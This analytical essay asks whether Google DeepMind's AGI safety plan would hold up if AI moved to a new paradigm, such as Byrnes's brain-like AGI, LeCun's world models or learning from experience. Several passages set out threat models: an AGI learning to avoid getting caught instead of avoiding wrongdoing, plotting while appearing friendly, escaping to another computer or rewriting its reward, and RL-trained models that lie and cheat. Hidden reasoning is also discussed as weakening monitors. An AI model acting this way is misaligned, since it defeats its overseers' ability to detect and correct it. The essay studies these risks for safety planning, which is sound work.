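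Some people accept that a new paradigm may come but doubt that it matters, since it would still be machine learning. Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI would be machine learning, but replies that methods within the field can differ enormously in what they can do and how hard they are to align. This is his most successful answer, and it doesn't depend on his numbers. MuZero and chatbots both use machine learning, but a technique for checking a chatbot's written reasoning wouldn't work on MuZero, which doesn't produce any.

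The last objection is that LLM agents, rather than people, will discover the new paradigm, making it another step in a continuous process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects LLMs to help only as tools, as programming software and search engines do. He adds that he wouldn't much care if he were wrong, because he wants to prepare for the world after the new paradigm arrives, and most other safety researchers are already working on the period before it.

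That is a reasonable way for one researcher to choose a topic, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If LLMs did most of the work of developing the new paradigm, there would already be many AI systems capable of research when it arrived. Some of them could work on safety, and the companies running them might be the first to learn of the new paradigm. Byrnes thinks AI of the new kind couldn't help much either, because by the time it was good enough at alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it.

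### Why brain-like AGI would be harder to align

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that today's LLMs are mostly well behaved because they imitate human writing, and that this reason wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI. A pretrained model writes what it predicts a person would write next. It reproduces kind and honest behaviour because human text contains a lot of it, and people who write kindly are usually not hiding a plot.

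Byrnes gives a partly made-up example to show how much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation. Before training, the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem might be $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, reinforcement learning from people's ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. One can measure each stage by how many times it doubles the chance:

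$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad \log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001} \approx 3.3 \qquad \log_2\frac{0.30}{0.01} \approx 4.9$$

Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings. By this measure, the later stages mostly select among things the model can already do. But their small share of the doublings is also enough to turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds.

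A brain-like AGI would learn from people's behaviour without automatically copying it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. People do often copy others for its own sake, because they have innate social drives such as the wish to fit in. An AI without such drives could learn all about kindness and be kind only when that was useful. Its desires would come from its reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each result earns.

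One might try to solve this by training a model on people's judgments of good and bad behaviour and using it as the reward function, as developers do with LLMs. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs because they don't optimise the reward very hard. Developers commonly train the model's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training, and the second term is a penalty, scaled by the constant $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_0$. A brain-like AGI would start with random behaviour, so it would have nothing worth staying close to and would have to optimise the reward hard to become capable at all. Byrnes expects it would then learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid doing wrong, since both earn the same reward.

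Even a good reward function might not be enough, because the system would have to judge a plan before carrying it out. It would do this with a learned estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward to expect from a situation $s$. In a common method, it corrects the estimate after each step, when it has received a reward $r$ and reached a new situation $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\bigr]$$

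The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the system learns, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight it gives later rewards. If the estimate is wrong about an ordinary action, the next update corrects it, but the correction comes too late for an action such as escaping to another computer or rewriting the reward function. Continual learning would make this harder, because an AGI that had good intentions during testing could change as it came up with new ideas.

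Byrnes says that, without new alignment techniques, people could be almost certain that a friendly-seeming AGI of this kind was plotting against them. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because it comes mostly from game-playing programs that exploited flaws in their rewards and from reasoning about a system that nobody has built. Greenblatt also suggested that developers could combine almost any paradigm with imitation of people. Byrnes doubts this would help, since a person who automatically repeated whatever others said would probably learn less. But developers could use imitation less crudely, and they would have a strong commercial reason to use the human data they already had.

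Humans are also an exception to Byrnes's warning, because on his account the brain learns by reinforcement, yet most people care about others. He sees this as a reason for hope. He thinks the genome creates compassion and the wish to follow norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the brain's reward function, and he is trying to work out what those lines are.

Much of Byrnes's argument would also apply to future LLMs, so the risk he describes could come from extending today's systems as well as from replacing them. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards success by any means, and he cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Developers who let LLMs keep changing their weights for years would need some way to choose which changes to keep. Byrnes expects that choosing by results would gradually wear away the good behaviour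 the models had learned from human text.

### World models, experience and hybrids

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks developers should replace LLMs. He believes LLMs alone will not reach human-level intelligence, but his alternative would still use large neural networks. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing that alternative.

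LeCun has several complaints about LLMs. They learn from text, which describes the physical world only indirectly. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large LLM gets from its training text. They also write one fragment at a time, and he argues that mistakes build up. If each fragment has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ fragments is correct is

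$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each fragment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The second assumption is false for models that check and correct their work, so this is a weak argument against current systems.

His alternative is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change. Developers might hide part of a video and train the network to predict a summary of the missing part, leaving out details such as the exact movement of every leaf. To act, the system would imagine the results of different sequences of actions and choose the one with the lowest cost:

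$$a^{*}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t} = f(\hat{s}_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the world model, $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted situation at step $t$, and $C$ is the cost. In 2025 Meta researchers trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the method is useful in robotics, but little evidence either way about whether it will lead to AGI. LeCun wants developers to make the system safe by building limits into the cost. They would have to write those limits correctly, and Byrnes raises the same problem about reward functions.

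David Silver and Richard Sutton focus more on how AI gets its data. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind and left in early 2026 to found his own company, and Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that developers are running out of good human data. They say agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

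They also want rewards to come from results in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam marks, rather than from a human rater's opinion of an action before its results are known. A rater who fails to recognise a good new strategy would teach the agent to avoid it. People would still have some control, because a network could learn from users' feedback which measurements to reward. For a user who wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked.

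Sutton went further in a September 2025 podcast interview, saying that LLMs have no real goal and no way to learn from what happens after they act. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. Shah and colleagues base much of their definition of the current paradigm on his essay, but Sutton doesn't think the pattern it describes favours LLMs.

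The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to things such as numbers, names and logical statements. In his early work, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it tended to output 1110. A person would have inferred the rule "copy the input", but the network had never been trained to produce a final 1.

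Modern networks are far more capable than that one and avoid many such failures because they train on far more examples. Marcus doubts that more examples will fix the underlying problem, since the real world will always produce situations the training data didn't cover. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He has since argued that LLMs that write and run code support his view, because the code does the symbolic part of the work. If he is right, developers are already moving towards hybrids without giving up LLMs.

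### What Google DeepMind's researchers expect

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also thinks current methods are probably missing something. In January 2026 he said he wasn't sure whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough for AGI, or whether it would take "one or two more really big, insightful innovations", but he leaned toward the second (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He mentioned continual learning, better memory, long-term planning, and context windows that store only what is important.

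Hassabis is sure, however, that large foundation models will be a key component of AGI, and he rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He thinks the only open question is whether AGI will need anything else. He would like to combine them with AlphaZero's methods, but he says nobody knows whether those methods will work outside games. Google has released an early feature that gives an assistant access to a user's personal data, but the underlying model doesn't change in response to that data, and Hassabis says nobody has yet found a way to make it do so.

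He is also open to systems that combine neural networks with other methods, and gives AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, as examples. But he doesn't think a system with a lot of hand-written knowledge could be AGI, because he considers learning essential to intelligence.

Hassabis's forecast that AGI is five to ten years away uses a more demanding definition than the plan's. His definition requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new style of art, and he would add physical skills. The plan is meant for Exceptional AGI, which only has to match the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks. Developers might therefore reach that level, or create dangerous capabilities, before they find the breakthroughs Hassabis has in mind.

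Genewein and colleagues are less sure that foundation models will take the company all the way. They write that the likely design of human-level AGI is clearer than ever but still not certain. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

The three numbers are the yearly gains from better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms. Growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would mean a roughly thousandfold increase. But they think the current paradigm could equally well reach its natural limits by then. They suggest that if human data runs out, models could learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world, much as Silver and Sutton propose.

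They also list paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are further scaling, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. Developers could follow several of these routes at once, so today's methods might reach AGI before a new paradigm arrives.

### How far these views conflict with the plan

Almost all these proposals fit Shah and colleagues' definition, because they rely on learning and search that improve with more computation and data. Fewer fit the plan's narrower focus on what foundation models could gain through gradient descent.

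| Proposal | Within the wide definition? | Within the narrower focus? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI (Byrnes) | Probably. It would learn and plan, though a new insight would matter more than scale. | No. It would learn from scratch. |
| World models (LeCun) | Yes | Mostly, if developers pretrain them on broad data by gradient descent |
| Learning from experience (Silver and Sutton) | Yes | Only if the agent starts as a foundation model |
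| Hybrids (Marcus) | Yes, unless hand-written knowledge does most of the work | The neural part only |
| Foundation models with continual learning (Hassabis) | Yes | Partly. The plan leaves changes in goals after training for later. |

Byrnes complains that most people in AI safety, including those at DeepMind, readily agree that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question as if they won't. A version of this complaint could be made about the plan, because its assumption is wide enough to include brain-like AGI, but most of the safeguards it describes are for foundation models.

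Byrnes's forecast also conflicts with parts of the plan that don't depend on how the paradigm is defined. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computation and research effort, whereas Byrnes expects a jump from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. They also rely on dangerous capabilities appearing first at a few central developers, but he expects that a small group could produce them with a few chips. If he is right on either point, the plan could fail even if AI still came from learning and search.

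Silver and Sutton disagree with the plan mainly about rewards. Google DeepMind's MONA training method replaces the reward for later results with an overseer's approval of each step, so that an agent doesn't learn long-term strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long-term results because they hope agents will find strategies that people wouldn't have thought of. A developer could use either method with the same foundation model, so even if the current paradigm continued, developers could reject the plan's safeguards in favor of training that produces more capable agents.

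## Will current methods last until AGI?

The critics who expect a different kind of AI could be right about what AGI needs and still be wrong about how soon it will replace today's methods. Shah and colleagues defend the current paradigm with six claims, mostly about the period to 2030. Three of them answer the worry that progress will stall, and three answer the worry that a rival will take over:

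1. Large increases in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI progress over the long run.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years.
3. That growth will keep producing meaningful gains in capability.
4. The current paradigm has a head start over any new rival in expertise and investment.
5. As long as it keeps delivering progress, people have less reason to invest in alternatives.
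6. There is little evidence of a mature alternative that shows similar promise.

Shah and colleagues consider the claim about past progress strongly supported, but they say the claim about future gains has only "reasonable support", and they admit that their argument about rival methods isn't decisive. That argument also depends on future gains, because developers have less reason to look elsewhere only while current methods keep improving. If progress stalled, a rival method would be more likely to replace them.

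### What has driven progress so far

The best evidence concerns the past. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss of a language model fell as developers used more computation $C$ to train it. It followed a power law across six orders of magnitude:

$$L(C) \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying their computation to improve models steadily. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

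Algorithms improved as well. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to train a network that could classify images as accurately as AlexNet, a famous network from that year. For language models, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together with the growth in computation, this gives

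$$4 \times 2.8 \approx 11$$

so effective computing power grew about elevenfold a year, close to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues.

This is good evidence that the inputs matter, but weaker evidence on whether progress needs new ideas. Almost any new idea in machine learning can count as a gain in efficiency, because it gets a better result from the same computation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% using later techniques. The claim would fit a history full of conceptual breakthroughs about as well as one in which developers only built larger versions of the same thing.

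### Whether computation can keep growing until 2030

For the next five years, Shah and colleagues rely mainly on Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study from 2024. It examines whether a training run in 2030 could use $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, and considers four possible obstacles:

- Electricity: a data-centre campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of between $10^{28}$ and $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, and companies had already discussed building campuses of that size.
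- Chips: manufacturers could probably supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run.
- Data: the growing stock of online text, together with images, video and other material, would probably be enough.
- Time: data takes a certain minimum time to pass through a network's layers, which limits how many training steps fit into a run, but this limit was still some way off.

None of these seemed to rule out the run. Since then, growth has roughly kept pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is 25 times as many as GPT-4, so developers still have to increase the number 400-fold. At the fourfold yearly growth that Shah and colleagues assume, this would take

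$$\frac{\ln 400}{\ln 4} \approx 4.3 \text{ years}$$

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so developers would reach that point in late 2029. The record may already be higher, because companies rarely publish these figures. The forum page *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used about $10^{27}$ operations.

Construction plans also make the target look physically possible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If a developer used the whole site for nine months to train one model, the run would be about 2,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That is a fifth of the target, with more than two years left to build larger sites or combine several.

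It is less clear whether anyone will pay for continued scaling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Shah and colleagues argue that the potential reward is huge, since workers' pay makes up more than half of the world's output and AI might do much of their work. AI revenue is growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

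The same analysis explains why the trend may be hard to sustain. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total, which roughly tripled in 2025. It and Anthropic could outpace the rest of the industry because they started with a small share, probably 15–20% of the world's working AI chips between them at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, then after five years they would have

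$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{5} \approx 84\%$$

They couldn't outpace the industry for much longer after that. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

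There are other signs that the growth in computing power is under strain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds hints of a further slowdown, though these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that five of the largest data center builders would soon spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses brought in.

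Developers have also been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would then fall to about $5/1.4 \approx 3.6$-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would have to buy or rent them.

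Even a company that can afford an enormous training run may have better uses for its chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of $10^{27}$ operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it had around 500,000. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for less than half of developers' spending on computing for research and development.

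Data could become a more serious problem than the 2024 study suggested. The forum analysis *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest model of 2028 will have only a quarter of the training data it could ideally use, and that the largest model of 2031 will have only a fifteenth. It therefore predicts smaller gains from pretraining after 2028.

Shah and colleagues claim only that growth at recent rates is plausible until 2030, and it still is. But their forecast is easier to believe for 2027 than for 2030, because the later growth depends much more on whether AI earns enough to pay for it. Even if growth slowed, it wouldn't necessarily stop. Companies that stopped increasing their spending would still add chips every year, and the chips would still improve.

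### Whether growth still pays off

The claim about future gains has held up well since Shah and colleagues published it. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 166, the highest score listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

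The tasks that AI systems can complete are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

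Some of the progress has been in a skill on which Shah and colleagues expected AI to lag. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples, to explain why they were deferring the problem of goal drift. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model had scored 97.5% on the original version. No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a much harder version, when the test was released in March 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with software OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. These results make a stall before dangerous capabilities look less likely, though they don't show that a model can go on learning for years, the ability Byrnes considers missing.

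Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and from giving models more computation while they work. According to Epoch AI, models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, less than half the overall rate. These results confirm that the current paradigm is working as Shah and colleagues define it, but anyone who had defined it as pretraining ever larger models could see them as evidence that it was reaching its limits and that progress was coming from something else.

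Albanie told Filan that he and his colleagues were writing this part of the paper in late 2024, before most of these gains, so they didn't stretch the definition afterwards to fit the results. The paper already counted search as one of the two main ways to turn computation into capability, and it reviewed studies in which models solved more problems when given more attempts. One of these, from 2021, found that developers of AlphaZero-type agents could reduce training and make up for it with more search during play. A reasoning model is still a foundation model that learns by gradient descent, so it also falls within the plan's narrower scope.

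An event supports a forecast only to the extent that the forecast could have failed. Progress could have stalled in 2025 or 2026 and didn't, so those two years are real evidence against the worry that current methods will stop improving. They are much weaker evidence that no rival method will appear, because if researchers had found a completely new way to train networks, it would probably have counted as learning and the assumption would still have held.

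### How much the head start protects

Shah and colleagues argue that money and skills give the current paradigm an advantage over new ones. The cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. The chip maker Nvidia grew about 30-fold in five years, and people enrolled 6.8 million times in AI courses on Coursera in 2023. Companies chose their data centres and trained their staff for today's methods, so a new paradigm would use both less efficiently.

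How much less efficient a rival method would be depends on how much it could use existing chips and engineers. LeCun's world models, Silver and Sutton's experience-based agents and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would all be machine learning, and many of the same chips and engineers could work on them. Chips for language models already have many other uses. Epoch AI points out that some of the world's AI computing power goes to recommending content, generating images, controlling robots and studying biology. A brain upload or an expert system would get much less from this equipment. The head start therefore protects current methods well against shifts that would break the wide definition, but much less against those that would take AI outside the plan's narrower scope.

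Computing power may help today's leading companies keep their lead even if new methods replace their current ones. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up. A company that adopted a new method in 2030 would already have the computing power.

Shah and colleagues raise a counterargument to their own claim about incentives. If computation keeps getting more expensive in total, investors will have more to gain from a method that needs less of it. That argument is stronger now than in 2025. At the current 3.5-fold growth in training costs, a run costing $1 billion would have a successor costing about $150 billion four years later:

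$$3.5^4 \approx 150$$

A method that needed a tenth of the computation would save $135 billion on that one run. Shah and colleagues still expect the vast majority of research investment to go to the current paradigm, because work on unproven alternatives is riskier and takes longer to pay off. They could also argue that anyone looking for savings will probably try to make existing models more efficient first.

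A rival approach can start with less money. LeCun and Silver both left large companies to pursue their own approaches, so some investors and researchers will back alternatives while current methods are still improving. These rivals have to build something competitive with far less than the roughly trillion dollars the industry spends each year. If Byrnes is right that a few chips would be enough for his kind of AGI, the difference in funding matters very little.

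Commercial incentives may also delay changes within the leading companies. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that companies have little reason to offer a continually learning model while they replace their models every few months, because each customer's copy would have to start learning again after an upgrade. The commenter offers no evidence, but this would explain why such models are absent without assuming that they are impossible to build.

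### Rivals and researchers' doubts

The last claim is that no mature alternative is nearly as promising. Shah and colleagues say they don't know of even an early-stage one that comes close, though they concede that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past and that they can't know about everything in development. LeCun's robot experiments are promising, but none of the proposals listed in the previous section competes with frontier models across a wide range of tasks.

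The absence of a rival to current methods is good evidence against their replacement only if people would expect to see the rival beforehand. If a new paradigm needs a decade of visible improvement, the current one will probably last until 2030. On Byrnes's account, the new method would look irrelevant until at most two years before superintelligence, so people would see no serious rival in 2026 whether or not one was coming in 2031.

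Many AI researchers doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The survey collected views from the wider community for a broad study of the field, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

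The survey result weakens the assumption less than it seems to, because the question was whether scaling would be *sufficient* for AGI. Hassabis also thinks it probably won't be, yet he expects foundation models to remain a key component. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel identified, including in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. Hassabis wants to add similar capabilities. Researchers could supply all of them through learning and search, which would still continue the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it.

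The survey had 475 respondents, but they could choose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, the study of intelligence in robots and other physical agents, and warns of self-selection bias. If the same share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would represent about 112 people. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies. Academics may be more independent of the companies' interests, but they may also have known less about unpublished work on reasoning models. All the respondents answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

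The survey is stronger evidence against the narrow forecast that current methods will reach AGI without major additions. It also shows that the confidence of a few leading companies doesn't represent the field.

### How long paradigms last

One can also ask how long a paradigm usually lasts, regardless of particular inputs and rivals. Filan raised this with Albanie, pointing out that nobody would expect the current paradigm to hold for a thousand years, so the arguments for it must fail at some point. Albanie replied that Google DeepMind would very likely revise its plan before then.

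Filan suggested a rough calculation based on Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance $p$ of a paradigm shift and that, before looking at the record, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ years without a shift, low values are more likely than high ones. The chance of no shift in the next $k$ years is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

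Filan considered counting seven, ten or twelve years since the paradigm began. Counting twelve gives a $13/18$ (72%) chance that it lasts another five years, and counting seven gives 62%.

Alexander uses a similar principle, Lindy's law, which predicts that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted $n$ years, the chance that it survives another $k$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

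By this estimate, a method has a 75% chance of going another third of its current age without an equally large advance, and a 50% chance of going as long again. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten a 25% chance that an equally large advance will arrive within three years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of something as revolutionary within about five years. Alexander argues that these chances are too high for people to ignore AGI for now, even if it needs a new paradigm.

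Both calculations depend heavily on when the clock starts. Using the milestones that Alexander lists, the chance of no comparable shift between 2026 and 2031 is:

| Start of the paradigm | Years by 2026 | Laplace's rule | Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 38% | 29% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) | 4 | 50% | 44% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 67% | 64% |
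| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 77% | 76% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 92% | 92% |

The right row depends on what counts as a shift. A replacement for the transformer would end the period that began in 2017, but it would probably still use learning and search at scale, so it wouldn't violate Shah and colleagues' assumption. The row with the oldest starting date is a closer fit for their wide definition, and it gives a figure above 90%. The plan's focus on foundation models and gradient descent is narrower, and the rows for transformers and deep learning, which fit it better, give between 64% and 77%. This partly supports Mowshowitz's view that the paper should be less certain, at least where its safeguards depend on the narrower forecast.

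Starting the clock at the most recent shift also ignores earlier ones. If we count one shift as large as deep learning in 70 years of AI research, Laplace's rule, extended to include that shift, gives an 87% chance of no other shift that large in the next five years. Counting two lowers the chance to 81%. People can disagree about how many shifts to count, so no single estimate is correct.

Calendar years may be the wrong measure in any case, because researchers make discoveries and there are more of them every year. As an invented example, suppose that the total amount of research ever done on AI doubles every four years. If Lindy's law applied to research effort rather than time, the chance of no shift in five years would be

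$$2^{-5/4} \approx 42\%$$

wherever the clock started. Alexander expects discoveries to become harder to find as a field grows, which usually keeps the time between them roughly constant. But he thinks the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and that AI systems will soon add to the effort, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait.

By any of these methods, the later AGI arrives, the less likely the current paradigm is to last until then. Counting from 2010, Laplace's rule gives an 81% chance of no shift as large as deep learning by 2030. The chance falls to 63% by 2036, the end of the period in which Hassabis expects AGI, and to 45% by 2047, the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The current paradigm assumption is therefore most likely to hold if AGI comes soon, which is also when a company most needs safeguards that are ready. The lower chances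 for later dates are a reason to fund other approaches for those dates.

### Where a new paradigm would start

Alexander also argues that forecasters can extend the current trend even if they expect a new paradigm, which would make the date of a shift less important. He says past paradigms became useful when they let developers keep scaling after an older method had stopped turning extra computation into better results. He expects leading companies to risk little on alternatives while LLMs still improve. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the companies to spend a few months trying alternatives researchers have already proposed, and to find one that works. Progress would then continue from about the level LLMs had reached, at about the same speed.

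The switch from convolutional networks to transformers in computer vision fits part of this. Transformers overtook convolutional networks only as training data grew, so a developer who always used the better method would have switched when the two performed equally well, without a sudden jump in performance.

But two methods can be equally good at the time of a switch and improve at very different speeds afterwards. This has happened within the current paradigm. Developers built reasoning models from earlier LLMs, so they started at roughly the same level, but their best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A forecast that extended the slower trend would have been right about the starting level but far too low two years later.

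Byrnes expects a much sharper break than in either of these examples. Alexander assumes that the leading companies will find the new method among existing proposals. Byrnes thinks the important algorithm is still undiscovered, so the companies would have nothing suitable to try if LLMs stalled. A small group might also discover it while LLMs were still improving, before anyone had seen the old method slow down.

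Alexander's point about computing power actually makes a sharp break more plausible. If Byrnes is right, developers could train a brain-like AGI with at most $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The training run for Grok 4 used 25,000 times as many. If developers had to build the data centres as they went, scaling up by that much would take more than six years at fivefold growth a year. If the data centres already existed, a company could do it in months, and several years of normal progress might happen almost at once.

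That would happen only if the new method improved with extra computation as smoothly as LLMs have. If early versions needed a huge cluster just to be competitive, as Greenblatt expects, much of the spare computing power would already be in use. The history of past methods supports Alexander and Greenblatt's view of how a new method would begin to take over. It gives much less support to Alexander's claim that progress would continue at the old speed, and that claim becomes riskier every year as data centres grow.

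## What becomes of the plan if a new paradigm arrives

Shah and colleagues accept that their assumption may be false. If progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, they expect much of their research to lose its relevance, but they say the plan will fail "relatively gracefully" because the danger will shrink too. If another paradigm takes over, they say many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and the company will have to reconsider its whole approach.

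The graceful failure might not last, because developers whose models had stopped improving would have a strong reason to look for a different method. The stall could then lead to a paradigm shift, and a company that had cut its safety research in the meantime would have fewer people ready for it.

The reference to "many" of the plans is also vague. A new paradigm could ruin one safeguard and leave another unaffected, depending on what each requires of the AI system.

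### Testing the plan part by part

Four possible changes put different kinds of strain on the plan:

- **Hidden reasoning.** A foundation model stops writing out its reasoning in language and does more of it in its internal activations.
- **Continual learning.** A foundation model goes on changing its weights while people use it.
- **Brain-like AGI.** A system learns from scratch with algorithms like the brain's, and needs only a few chips, as Byrnes expects.
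- **Hardly any learning.** Programmers write most of the system's knowledge by hand, and it relies on rules and search.

Of these, only a system that hardly learns would clearly fall outside the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it.

The plan's safeguards include *capability evaluations*, which are sets of tasks that indicate whether a model could do serious damage or help someone else do it. *Access control* limits which tools, files and networks a system can use. *Protection of model weights* is meant to stop thieves from copying a model, since anyone with the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

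The table gives a judgement of how well each part of the plan would work. These judgements are inferences from what each safeguard requires, because nobody has tested the safeguards on the kinds of system that differ more from today's.

| Part of the plan | What it needs | Hidden reasoning | Continual learning | Brain-like AGI | Hardly any learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Actions that people can judge with AI help, and training that uses the judgements | Weaker | Must continue after release | Doubtful | Helps only with design and testing |
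| Robust training | A training phase with lasting effects | Mostly works | Later learning may undo it | Doubtful | Does not apply |
| Monitoring | Behaviour that a checker can understand in time to stop it | Weaker | Needs constant retesting | Works only where developers install it | Works |
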